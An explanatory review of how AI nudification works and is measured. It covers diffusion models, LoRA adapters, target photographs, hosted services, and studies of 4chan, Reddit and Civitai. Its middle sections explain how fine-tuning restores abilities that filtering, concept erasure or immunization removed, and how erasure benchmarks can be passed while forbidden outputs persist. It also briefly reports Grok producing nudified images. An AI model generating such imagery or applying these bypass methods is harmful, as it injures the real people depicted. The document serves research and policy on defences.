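# The resource stack behind AI nudification: image models, LoRA adapters, target photographs and interfaces

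## What AI nudification is, what it is made with and how it has been measured

AI nudification is the use of generative AI to make or alter an image so that a real person appears nude or in a sexual scene without their consent. It usually starts with an ordinary picture, such as a yearbook portrait or a social media post. The result may be a still image or a short video, and the person in it may never find out that it exists.

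In law and policy, non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images of an identifiable adult made or shared without that person's consent, whether they were taken with a camera or generated by AI. If the person shown is a child, the term is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which applies regardless of permission because children cannot consent. Many laws also count synthetic images as CSAM. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) also count threats to make or publish an intimate image as NCII, since blackmailers can profit from the threat alone. They report that activists reject the phrase "deepfake pornography" because it suggests that the person shown agreed to take part. Academic papers also use the acronyms SNEACI, SNCII and AIG-NCII for AI-made NCII, and their differences in scope rarely matter.

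Nudification, as defined here, is non-consensual, so an adult who uses software to make a nude image from their own photograph has not nudified anyone. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025), a study of twenty nudification websites, acknowledges that such tools could have consensual uses.

### An invented body and a real person

A photograph of a clothed person holds no record of the body under the fabric, so a nudification model generates a plausible one based on the bodies in its training images. Gibson and colleagues call the result a prediction. Advertising for these tools tends to promise a look beneath someone's clothes, which no software can deliver. An undressing program from 2019 shows the dependence on training images clearly. According to Ding and colleagues, it could not produce images of men because its training set contained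 only women.

A nudified image reveals nothing about the person's body, but it still does harm because the face is real and people who know the person will recognise it. Gibson, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification*, write that synthetic images can hurt people in the same ways as real ones. The longer study of the twenty websites points to serious effects on mental health, and to creators who use the images for extortion or harassment. Ding and colleagues describe effects on people who have not yet been targeted. Women and girls withdraw from online spaces for fear of abuse, and some schools in Australia and South Korea now let pupils remove their photographs from the yearbook.

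*Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies online harms, found that control and power, as well as sexual gratification, motivate requests for nudified images. Some users post the images publicly to degrade the target as widely as possible. The disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz, herself a target, says in Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* that the deeper purpose is to humiliate women, especially those who speak out. If that is the aim, it hardly matters whether viewers believe the image is real. An "AI-generated" label would leave most of this harm in place, though it would help against deception and perhaps some blackmail.

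### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most open image generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. To train one, a developer takes a picture from a very large captioned collection, mixes it with random noise, and has a neural network estimate what the noise was. In the usual notation,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the original picture, $\epsilon$ is the noise and $x_t$ is the mixture at step $t$. As $t$ rises, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 (a clean picture) to almost 0 (pure static). The network receives the mixture, the step number and the caption. Training adjusts its parameters so as to shrink the squared error between the estimated noise and the real noise. After enough pictures, the estimates are good at every level of damage.

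To generate an image, the software reverses this process. It starts from pure static, subtracts a little of the estimated noise, runs the network again on the slightly cleaner result, and repeats until a picture remains. The training collection usually contains no copy of that picture. Some newer models use a related method called flow matching, which also turns noise into an image in small steps. The difference does not matter for what follows.

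Text can guide the process because the network was trained on captioned pictures. The software converts the user's words into numbers and feeds them to the network at every step, so each estimate moves towards the kind of picture that had similar captions in training.

A photograph can also guide image generation. The software may start from a photograph with some noise added, so that the result keeps its layout. It may keep part of the photograph unchanged and generate only the rest, a technique called in-painting, which has many innocent uses in photo editing. Or it may give the model the photograph as a reference alongside the text prompt.

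A text prompt alone cannot produce a private person's likeness, because the model's training data contains few if any images of that person's face. To depict that person, a user needs another source for the likeness.

### Photographs, scenes and videos

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 nudified items from one board of 4chan, an anonymous image forum, and sorted them into three kinds. About 10% were altered photographs, in which the model replaces the clothing in a real picture and leaves the face and background alone. Another 56% were wholly generated scenes, in which the model produces the setting, the pose and the likeness. The remaining 34% were videos, most of them five to eight seconds long. A model typically generates a video of this kind from one ordinary photograph and a line of text.

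The figure for altered photographs is probably too low. The researchers first ran a commercial detector for AI-made images and counted every sexual image it flagged as a generated scene. Only the images that passed as real went on to an undressing detector, so any altered photograph that the commercial detector flagged was miscounted as a generated scene. The undressing detector was also trained on only 206 images. For the video figure, the researchers checked 200 videos by hand, found that more than 98% were AI-made sexual content, and counted all 8,203 videos as such.

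The three kinds are worth distinguishing mainly because they depend on different ingredients. An altered photograph keeps the face from the original, and a video animates the photograph, so neither requires a model already trained on pictures of the person. A generated scene needs another source for the likeness, often a file trained on many pictures of the target. Cui and colleagues put the price of a video clip on one commercial service at about seventeen times that of an image, which partly explains why stills remain the majority.

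### From face swaps to a single photograph

The abuse is older than the current technology. In December 2017, Reddit users were using face-swapping software to put famous women's faces onto the bodies of pornographic performers. Their forum had more than 90,000 subscribers. After Reddit banned it in February 2018, many members moved to MrDeepFakes, a site with a video collection and a technical help forum that operated until May 2025. Face swapping took skill and plenty of footage, but people without these could commission a video on MrDeepFakes for an average of $87.50, according to a figure quoted by Gibson and colleagues in their essay.

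The 2019 undressing program did one thing only and demanded no skill. Ding and colleagues give it more than 95,000 active users.

In 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that anyone could download. Models whose trained parameters are public, called open-weight models, run on the user's own machine without the developer's oversight, and anyone can train them further. Civitai, a website for sharing image models, opened in November 2022. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that a model tagged "Celebrity" appeared there the same month. According to Indicator, by 2023 anyone with an internet connection and one photograph of a woman could target her.

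Since 2024, the models have improved and begun to generate video. Black Forest Labs released Flux, a newer open image model, in August 2024. Uploads of models that imitate real people jumped that month, and by December Civitai was receiving almost 2,400 of them a month. Open video models such as Hunyuan and Wan can animate a single still image. General-purpose chatbots have also produced nudified images, most visibly xAI's Grok from late 2025. Prices have fallen too. The websites in the Gibson study charged an average of 64 cents per image in 2024.

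### Four parts and two routes

Someone who nudifies a picture today draws on up to four things.

- A base model, the general-purpose image or video model on which others build, supplies the ability to produce realistic pictures at all.
- A LoRA adapter supplies what the base model lacks, such as one person's likeness or a type of sexual content. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation, a way of changing a model's behaviour with a small add-on file while its own weights stay as they were.
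- Photographs of the target supply the identity, either as one picture that goes straight into the model or as a collection for training an adapter.
- An interface joins the pieces and spares the user from writing code.

People use this stack either locally or through a hosted service. Local users download the model and any adapters and run them on their own computers, where no company can see or refuse the request. Users of a hosted service supply a photograph, and often a payment, to a website, app, bot or chatbot that generates the image on someone else's computers. Regulators can reach a hosted service through its operator, suppliers and bank account. They have fewer ways to intervene in local use, and most of those apply where people publish and share the model and adapter files.

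Running models at home and using hosted services attract different groups of people. *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compared 4chan with Reddit. On 4chan, experienced users disliked commercial services and taught newcomers to run models at home. On Reddit, promoters sent curious users to hosted services, often through referral links that earned the promoters credits or a commission.

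Some people hire someone instead. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* counted 593 offers of AI-made sexual content on a mainstream freelance marketplace, including offers to train custom sexual adapters. This category is wider than nudification, so not all 593 offers are relevant here, but 82.8% included features that enable deepfakes.

The stack is much better documented on the local route, because the files are on public websites that list their names, tags and download counts. Operators of nudification websites say only that they use AI, and Ding and colleagues know of no study that has established which models these websites run. It is reasonable to suspect that many rely on the same open models, since these are free and easy to adapt.

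Ding's team also drew a wider map, based on more than a hundred sources from research, journalism, advocacy and law. It sorts the technologies behind AI-made NCII into eleven categories with five roles:

- Creation: training datasets, generative models, and the interfaces to them.
- Distribution: the channels on which people post the images.
- Proliferation and discovery: communities that help members make deepfakes, search engines, advertising platforms, and app stores.
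- Infrastructure: developer platforms, where people share models and code, and critical service providers such as cloud hosts and sign-in services.
- Monetization: payment processors.

The four-part stack covers part of this map in more detail, mostly the creation role and the developer platforms. The map treats an adapter as another variant of a generative model and has no separate category for the photograph a user uploads. These distinctions matter because a rule that works on a base model may do nothing about an adapter, and neither kind of rule covers the photograph. The map better shows how much else an abuser depends on and how little of it the law covers. Of 63 American state laws that the team read, five explicitly target a technology company or tool-maker of any sort.

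### The measurement studies

Most of the available figures on the stack come from five studies, four of which have already been mentioned. The fifth is *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), which searched eight model-hosting platforms for text-to-image models that advertise a use the platforms' own rules prohibit or restrict.

| Study | Place | Period | Sample | Method | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
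| Gibson and colleagues | Nudification websites, viewed from the US | July 2024 | 20 websites | Structured walkthrough of each site; no uploads, no purchases | What the sites really deliver, to how many people, and with which models |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Civitai and Hugging Face | November 2022 to December 2024 | 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity"; a separate set of 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux variants | Analysis of tags, names and descriptions; hand labelling of the separate set | Models that their makers never published; what users did with the downloads |
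| Medeiros and colleagues | A recurring 4chan thread and six Reddit forums | 9 June to 21 November 2025 | 282,154 4chan comments; 78,308 Reddit submissions | Text only: hand coding, then automated labels and keyword filters | The images themselves; individual users, as over 95% of the 4chan posts are anonymous |
| Cui and colleagues | One 4chan board | 27 January to 8 March 2026 | 24,105 nudified items from 80,366 posts | Automated detectors for nudity, AI generation, undressing and celebrity | Hosted services and private groups; detector errors |
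| Wang and colleagues | Eight model-hosting platforms | October 2022 to May 2026 | 23,947 models for prohibited or restricted uses | Search with 99 keywords, then classification of listings by a language model | Models with discreet listings; models made only for image editing or video |

The units differ from row to row (websites, models, posts, pictures), so the totals cannot be added up or compared as a trend. Even the two studies of model-hosting platforms measure different things. Hawkins and colleagues counted models that imitate a real person, whatever their purpose. Wang and colleagues counted models for any of ten kinds of prohibited or restricted service, including violence and copyright infringement, and labelled only 935 of their 23,947 as real-person likenesses. They also counted versions and copies separately, so 23,947 is not the number of distinct models.

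The drop from 34,439 to 935 does not show progress. Wang's team searched for words that signal a forbidden use, which could miss a listing that consists of an actress's name. Their data also run to May 2026, a year after Civitai removed models of real people, so much of what Hawkins counted was no longer on the site.

Of the models in the Hawkins study, 14.5% carried the tag "sexy", 0.2% "nude" and 0.1% "nsfw", so the tags do not support Ding and colleagues' description of most of them as sexual. The real share made with sexual use in mind must be higher than the explicit tags suggest, because Civitai's rules already forbade sexual depictions of real people and uploaders had good reason to avoid such tags, but how much higher is unknown. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and the almost 15 million downloads they recorded cannot show what people made with the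 models.

Two of the studies seem to contradict each other on how often requests for an image get a response. Medeiros and colleagues found that 0.4% did (62 out of 17,702), while Cui and colleagues found 22.6% (3,814 out of 16,876). Part of the gap may be real, because Cui's board exists for requests and the thread Medeiros followed is more of a workshop. Part of it comes from the method. Medeiros's team did not look at images, and counted a request as answered only if someone replied to that post with a file or a resource. Cui's team used face matching to look for the same person anywhere in the thread, and believe they still missed some. Cui's figure is the better guide to whether a stranger who asks for a nudified picture is likely to get one, at least on a board meant for requests.

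The automated labels also vary in reliability. Medeiros's team tested theirs against 200 hand-labelled posts, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. Labels for mentions of a resource, such as an adapter or an interface, scored 0.92, while labels for what a poster was doing, such as sharing or asking, scored 0.68. Their counts of which tools people discuss are therefore more reliable than their counts of who helped whom. Wang's classifier matched human judgement on 90% of a sample of 500 models.

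Gibson's study is the smallest and oldest, and it is still one of the few to examine hosted services closely. The team uploaded no photographs, because that would have given a real person's picture to a possibly hostile operator. Their findings therefore describe what twenty sites advertised in the summer of 2024, and some of those sites may have delivered less.

All five studies count only public material, so they miss pictures that someone makes on their own computer and keeps or sends to a few classmates. Hawkins and colleagues expect that the models they counted are a small part of the total, because many people will train a model at home and never upload it, and a single download can yield any number of images. The private material may also be worse. Long-standing 4chan users told others that they saved their "more extreme" material for encrypted groups, partly because they thought the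 law did not reach there. Operators of hosted services presumably know how many pictures they produce, but outsiders can only rely on their advertising. One site in the Gibson sample claimed more than 100,000 users a day. None of the five studies estimates the total number of people who have been nudified.

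## Open image models and the limits of safeguards built into them

The base model provides most of the ability needed to make a nudified picture. In training it learns general visual knowledge, such as how skin looks in window light, how an elbow bends and how a room looks in perspective. Adapters and photographs of the target only steer this ability towards one face or one kind of scene.

In a test by Wang and colleagues, general-purpose image models produced pictures that were, on average, nearly as harmful as those from models specialised for forbidden content. The test gave 34 prompts for such content to 170 specialised models from the researchers' collection and to the 18 general-purpose models they were built on. Another AI model scored each picture for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The general-purpose models averaged 3.07, and the specialised ones averaged 3.42 on prompts from their own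 speciality. These scores covered violence, drugs and other themes as well as sex, so the gap for sexual content alone may be wider.

Cui and colleagues cite an earlier study in which base Stable Diffusion models produced sexual images from plain requests but did poorly at depicting specific named people.

### Combining things learned apart

An image model can draw a giraffe in a library even if its training data contains no such picture, because it learned giraffes from some photographs and libraries from others. Each denoising step uses the whole prompt, so "giraffe" and "library" both shape the same picture.

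*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute and MIT, cites theoretical work on how models become able to combine separate abilities. According to that work, the combination appears once the model has learned each part reliably, because the separate abilities multiply. As a rough illustration, if a model succeeds at one part with probability $a$ and at the other with probability $b$, it succeeds at both together with probability near $a \times b$.

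Deleting pictures of a forbidden combination from the training data therefore achieves little while pictures of both parts remain. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about CSAM: a model that has seen children and adult sexual content separately may combine them without having seen abuse material. Removing one of the parts does prevent the combination, but anyone who later restores that part also restores the combination.

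Nudification of an adult combines a naked or sexual body with the likeness of a real person. The likeness usually comes after the model's release, from the user's photograph or an adapter, and the developer controls neither. The developer can therefore remove only the nudity, unless it removes people altogether. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model whose developers removed people, and which then could not be made to draw anyone, clothed or unclothed. This made the model safe but not very useful.

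Add-ons also make image models harder to test. Police may seize a computer with a base model and several add-ons, none of which produces non-consensual intimate imagery alone. According to Mai and colleagues, it is unclear how to measure what each component contributes to that ability. A base model can therefore pass a safety test on its own and still supply most of what an abuser needs.

### Which models turn up in practice

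Cui and colleagues estimated which models people had used for the material on 4chan by running it through a commercial detector that ranks likely source models, and taking the top result. The Stable Diffusion family, including the larger SDXL released in 2023, accounted for 42.4% of the wholly generated scenes, and Flux for 15.3%. For each video, they tested five frames and took the majority result. Wan, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 66.5% of the videos, and Hunyuan for 7.3%.

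These figures are based on the classifier's top guess for each image, which the team accepted however weak it was. The team left out altered photographs because the detector often misclassifies them as real, so the models behind that tenth of the material are unknown. This kind of detector also can't show where a model ran, since a picture from a paid website that uses SDXL presumably looks much like one made with SDXL on a home computer.

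The mix of models also depends on the target. SDXL produced 36.4% of scenes showing celebrities and 18.2% of those showing other people. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the many SDXL adapters for particular celebrities. In video, Wan produced 61.0% of celebrity clips and 70.7% of the rest, a smaller difference in the opposite direction.

Wang's data point to the same few model families. Of the 22,135 models whose makers named a base model, 14,246 (64%) build on SDXL or community derivatives of it, and 4,812 (22%) build on earlier versions of Stable Diffusion. Another 1,960 (9%) build on Flux, and 830 (4%) on Z-Image, a newer open model. The count covers every kind of forbidden service, including many copies of copyrighted characters, so it is better evidence of what hobbyists like to build on than of what is used for nudification.

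Popularity explains part of Wan's lead too. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared ten families of open video models by how often each came up in searches for sexual and for ordinary content. On Civitai, Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos attributable to one of the ten, but also for 91% of the ordinary ones. The gap was much wider on Reddit, where Wan had 40% of the hits in three sexual forums and 16% in three ordinary ones.

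### Filtering the training data

Developers can intervene earliest by choosing the training data. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION-5B, a public collection of links to captioned web images, released in March 2022. Its compilers had searched it for known CSAM using digital fingerprints and keywords, and had scored each image for likely sexual content. A researcher still found CSAM in it in December 2023, and the compilers published a cleaned version in August 2024. Ding and colleagues list two other general-purpose collections, ImageNet and LAION-400M, among those in which researchers have found pornography, NCII or CSAM. Cleaning a collection does not change models already trained on it, and people still use those models.

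Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on largely unfiltered data. For version 2, it removed images that LAION had scored as highly sexual, and then, as far as Kamachee and colleagues can tell, it went back to training on sexual content for SDXL. These changes amount to a natural experiment, and Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for the results.

| Version | First release | Filter for sexual content | Search hits for sexual images | Adapted models tagged as sexual | Sexual models per 100 others |
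|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | August 2022 | Weak | More than 179,000 | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | November 2022 | Yes | 128 | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | Not disclosed | More than 300,000 | 19,015 | 69 |

Published sexual adaptations fell roughly 200-fold from version 1 to version 2, mostly because hardly anyone built on version 2 for any purpose. The ratios in the last column imply that non-sexual adaptations also fell roughly 80-fold, from about 75,000 to fewer than a thousand. Sexual adaptations fell more steeply, so their number per hundred non-sexual ones dropped from 49 to 20.

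The filter may have driven people away from version 2. Reddit users complained that the model was poor at nudity, celebrities and the styles of particular artists. Kamachee and colleagues say that changes in the model's design or in community taste may also have contributed. Users who disliked version 2 still had version 1, and SDXL arrived eight months later. The episode is therefore good evidence that filtering can make one model unattractive for sexual images, but not that fewer people were nudified. Creţu and colleagues also note that later tests still produced sexually explicit pictures with version 2.

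Creţu's study is the most careful test of filtering so far. It concerns CSAM, where the obvious pictures to remove are those of children, a category much easier to define than sexual conduct. The team tested more than twenty automated ways of finding children in captioned pictures. The best found 94% of them and wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without a child. Applied to a training collection of 2.3 million images, it removed 27% of them and still left an estimated 9,800 pictures of children. At the same error rate, a collection of billions would still contain millions of pictures of children after filtering.

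The team then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two collections. Researchers cannot lawfully generate CSAM to see whether a defence works, so they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, and asked human raters whether each picture showed one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $r$, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is the smallest $n$ for which

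$$1-(1-r)^n \ge 0.95$$

For the filtered models $n$ was at most 12, which corresponds to a little over one success in five attempts. Filtering changed the pictures, and the children in them looked at least six years older to the raters, but a safeguard that fails within a dozen attempts offers little protection. It is uncertain how far the result applies to sexual imagery, because glasses are common in photographs and easy to draw.

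The outcome was worse for open-weight models, because fine-tuning can restore an ability that filtering removed. It brought the filtered models almost level with the unfiltered ones. Fine-tuning also worked in a test that simulated a perfect filter, using a Pokémon character that first appeared after an existing model had finished training. The model could not draw the character from any description the team tried, but it learned to after fine-tuning. Filtering also made no measurable difference to how well a model could later learn a particular person's likeness.

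Creţu and colleagues measure security by the time an attacker needs:

$$t_1 + t_2\,Q \ge t_{\max}$$

Here $t_1$ is the time it takes to adapt the model, $t_2$ the time to make and check one picture, and $Q$ the number of attempts. The developer sets $t_{\max}$ long enough to deter users, such as twenty years. Users usually cannot adapt a closed model, so the filter has to make $Q$ very large. With an open model, $t_1$ would have to approach the time needed to train a model from scratch, and it is far shorter. The paper concludes that current filters offer "limited protection to closed-weight models and no protection to open-weight models".

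Kamachee and colleagues read the evidence more favourably and count filtering among the most useful things a developer can do. The two teams hardly disagree about the facts. Creţu's team finds that a determined person can get around filtering, while Kamachee's team considers whether fewer people will try. The history of version 2 suggests that people will not try with that model, at least while another is available.

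Filtering can make a model less useful to people with no bad intentions. On one of Creţu's two collections, removing images of children made it harder to generate a picture of a playground, presumably because most of the playground images included children. Prompts for "woman" and "mother" became less likely to produce young women. The study did not test a nudity filter, but one would probably have side effects too, for instance on life drawing, medical illustration and images of breastfeeding.

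A filter described in a technical report may also remove little in practice. Wan's technical report has one sentence about removing inappropriate content from the training data and doesn't specify how strict the filter was. Wan's popularity for sexual video could mean that the filter was weak or that users have restored the ability it removed. Kamachee and colleagues asked Alibaba for details and received no answer.

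### Erasing a concept after training

In concept erasure, also called unlearning, the developer adjusts a finished model's weights until a request for unwanted content produces something else, such as a clothed figure in the same pose. This takes far less computation than retraining on cleaner data, which helps explain its popularity with researchers. At least seven new methods appeared in 2026.

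Most teams test nudity erasure by running the model on a standard set of 4,703 prompts before and after erasure and comparing how many detections an automatic nudity detector makes. The prompts tend to produce sexual or violent pictures, often without asking for them outright. *Z-Erase* (2026) reports 649 detections for Z-Image Turbo, a fast version of Z-Image, before erasure. Researchers also check that harmless prompts still produce natural-looking pictures that match the text, and many try prompts written to get around the erasure.

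The tests have proved unreliable. *VisualErase* (2026) found that a widely used nudity detector often flags censored or non-explicit pictures, which would make erasure look worse than it is. Tests can also make erasure look better than it is, which is more worrying. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) showed that a model can pass a benchmark with one set of starting noise and still produce forbidden pictures with another, even when the prompt isn't designed to trick it. The paper calls this a "safety illusion". The choice of test model also matters. *VisualErase*, published in October 2026, ran its experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022.

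Fine-tuning defeats plain erasure about as easily as it defeats filtering. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the model on his paintings. The model regained the style so quickly that the erasure gave practically no protection against an attacker. Many newer methods do not address this problem. *TEA* (2026), for example, defends against hostile prompts and leaves resistance to fine-tuning outside its scope. That is reasonable for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it omits the main danger when anyone can download the weights.

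Some of these methods can also erase a named person. *VisualErase* removed Taylor Swift, and *Z-Erase* tested erasure on a range of celebrities. Erasure may be worth doing for famous people, whose faces appear many times in the training data. It cannot protect a schoolgirl or a colleague, because the model never learned her face and the user supplies it.

Erasing a concept from an image model can worsen the pictures it makes for legitimate users. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) found that some of the methods that best withstand hostile prompts noticeably degrade unrelated pictures and need a great deal of computing, while methods that need less computing erase less reliably. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) describes models that were still vulnerable after unlearning and had also become worse at depicting harmless subjects.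 Both papers present their own methods as improvements, which could bias their criticism of others, but their findings agree with each other and with the rest of the field.

Erasing nudity from a model also restricts art. Several of the example prompts in *TEA* ask for a painting or a sketch of a nude woman, and after a successful erasure the model no longer produces one. The same standard would exclude many works in art museums. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that the technique may suppress legitimate artistic, educational and cultural expression, and that someone could use it for deliberate censorship.

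### Training that resists later fine-tuning

Some researchers have therefore tried to make the fine-tuning itself fail. They call this model immunization. Abdalla's method, GIFT, alternates between two tasks. One is ordinary training on harmless pictures, so that the model keeps its general ability. The other damages its grip on the unwanted material by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{immunize}} = \mathcal{L}_{\max} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$$

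The term $\mathcal{L}_{\max}$ is the usual training error on the unwanted pictures with its sign reversed, so that training makes the model worse at producing them. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$ pushes the network's internal signals for those pictures towards random noise, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The noise term is there because a model that no longer produces the pictures can still hold information about them internally, which someone could later recover.

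The team tested GIFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 26 objects, ten artists' styles and a small set of pornographic pictures. When fine-tuned on Van Gogh's paintings, the protected model resisted at first, then began to reproduce those paintings but could not apply the style to a new subject. Kamachee and colleagues report that GIFT withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content. This improves on plain erasure, but it only delays an attacker, who can keep trying once they have the weights.

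In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four immunization methods, mainly on artists' styles and image classification. They found that the protection often weakens badly when the attacker's fine-tuning differs from the kind the developer had prepared for. GIFT was not among the four, but since these related methods often failed, a developer would be unwise to release a model based only on GIFT's own tests.

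Immunization can also make an open model harder to adapt, and adaptability is what makes open models valuable. In Abdalla's experiments, an earlier method, IMMA, strongly blocked the unwanted material but made the model worse at harmless subjects and harder to fine-tune on them. GIFT does less damage but is also less effective at blocking unwanted material. No study has yet shown a method that permanently blocks sexual fine-tuning without impairing the model's other abilities.

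### Licence terms

A licence forbids certain uses of a model, and users accept it before downloading, but it does not change the model itself. Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion under a licence and a user agreement, with a safety filter that local users could switch off. Kamachee and colleagues consider such terms effectively unenforceable for open weights, because the developer cannot see what people do with the downloaded model. Mai and colleagues say that developers can at least use a sign-up form to record who downloaded a model.

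Nobody has properly tested whether licence terms deter misuse, but usage figures hint that they may make little difference. Of the ten developers of open video models in Kamachee's study, five prohibit NCII in their licences and five do not mention it. Stable Video Diffusion's licence has two sections on NCII, among the most detailed wording, yet the model accounted for 46% of the search hits in sexual Reddit forums, against 24% in ordinary ones. Wan, whose licence has no such clause, showed a similar pattern.

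The best argument for having the clause anyway is that it places almost no burden on honest users. It might also help a hosting site or a court show that the developer never permitted the use.

Some developers add invisible watermarks to their model's pictures. These can help police work out which model made an image, but they cannot stop anyone from making one. Mai and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether fine-tuning removes the watermarks.

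### Careful and careless developers

Few developers report using any of these measures. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for the ten video models and wrote to all ten developers. Two had filtered sexual content from the training data, though one said so only by email, and two had tested what sexual content the model could produce. None reported erasure or resistance to fine-tuning, and none had tested the model after fine-tuning, although people mostly misuse fine-tuned versions. None described a staged release, in which a developer first offers a model online, monitors abuse and publishes the weights later. The team searched only English-language reports, and developers may do more than they write down, but a company that had put serious effort into safeguards would have good reason to mention it.

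OpenAI and Stability AI provided the clearest contrast between developers in 2022. In April, OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which people could use only through the company's servers. OpenAI filtered sexual images from the training data, blocked prompts with celebrities' names and checked the output. Researchers later got some sexual pictures past these measures, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make NCII at scale. In August, Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights, and abusers were using them within months. Keeping a model closed does not always prevent abuse, as the abuse of Grok shows, but it lets the owner change the safeguards after release, which Stability AI could not do for weights it had already published.

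### The dispute over open release

Open weights also have substantial benefits. They keep a powerful technology from belonging to a handful of companies, and they let outsiders examine how it works. For example, Creţu, Abdalla and Li all ran their safeguard experiments on Stable Diffusion's published weights or design. Artists and hobbyists adapt open models to styles and subjects that no company would support. Some adults also make sexual images of themselves or of invented people, which harms nobody and may be protected speech in some countries. A model that can make these images has nearly all the capabilities required to make NCII, so a developer cannot remove the capacity for abuse without also affecting legitimate uses. Kamachee and colleagues accept most of this. They do not call for a ban on powerful open models, and they concede that a staged release would burden academics and small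 developers more than large companies.

The main objection to safeguards is that they come too late. Many people already have copies of models without them, so a developer who adds safeguards only sends users to other developers' unprotected models. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, and what happened to Stable Diffusion 2 fits it fairly well.

Supporters of built-in safeguards argue that making misuse less convenient reduces it, even if determined users can get around the safeguards. Many of the people who make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) are teenagers with little technical skill. Similarly, one study of online piracy found that removing links to pirated films from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, even though the films were still available elsewhere. Early releases also matter because tools, guides and communities grow around the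 first capable model. If that model is released carelessly, more caution with later models cannot undo the growth it has already enabled.

The comparison with piracy is imperfect because everyone who wants a pirated film faces the inconvenience of finding one, whereas one skilled person can restore a missing ability to an open model and publish the result. A website can then sell it to people with no skill. A safeguard in the base model therefore mainly hinders the people who build adapters and services. It slows a teenager only if hosting sites and app stores also block access to the finished product.

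Safeguards are probably more useful for video than for still images. Still-image models from 2022 and 2023 are already good enough for this kind of abuse, so abusers lose little if later models are filtered. Open video models have only recently become convincing, and most of the clips on 4chan last a few seconds. Longer or more realistic clips will require models not yet released by developers, who can still decide what goes into the training data.

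## LoRA adapters and what they change

A general-purpose image model cannot draw some things its users want, such as an obscure comic artist's style, a minor game character or somebody's own dog. Users usually add these with a LoRA adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft proposed the technique for language models in *LoRA* (2021), because GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was too big to retrain and store separately for every new task. Hobbyists later applied it to image models, and most of the image models that people now publish for forbidden uses are LoRA adapters.

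### The arithmetic of a small file

Much of a neural network consists of layers that multiply a list of numbers by a large grid of numbers, called a weight matrix. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in the grid. Low-rank adaptation leaves the grid alone and adds a correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

- $W$ is the original weight matrix, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. It stays frozen throughout training.
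- $B$ is a tall, narrow matrix with $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ is a short, wide one with $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Their product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$, so the two can be added.
- $r$ is the rank, a number much smaller than $d$ or $k$.
- $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. Dividing it by $r$ reduces the need to retune the training when someone chooses a different rank.
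- $W'$ is the matrix that the adapted model uses.

Training changes only $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts as all zeros, so $BA$ is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. The correction grows during training.

A 3,072 by 3,072 matrix holds 9,437,184 numbers. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ each hold 3,072 × 16 = 49,152 numbers, so LoRA trains 98,304 in total, or about 1% of the original. In general the fraction is $r(d+k)/dk$, so doubling the rank doubles the size of the adapter.

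It may seem odd that changing so little is enough. Hu and colleagues suspected that adapting a model to a task needs changes in only a few directions, and for GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two could suffice where the full rank was 12,288. Writing the product as a sum helps to explain why:

$$BA = \sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i^{\top}$$

Here $b_i$ is a column of $B$ and $a_i^{\top}$ is a row of $A$. Each term measures how strongly the layer's input matches the cue $a_i$, and adds that much of $b_i$ to the output. In an adapter trained on woodcut prints, one cue might respond to a request for a woodcut, and the matching $b_i$ would push the picture towards thick black lines, though real adapters seldom separate features so neatly. The base model can already draw trees, boats and faces, so the adapter only has to store what makes a woodcut look different from a photograph.

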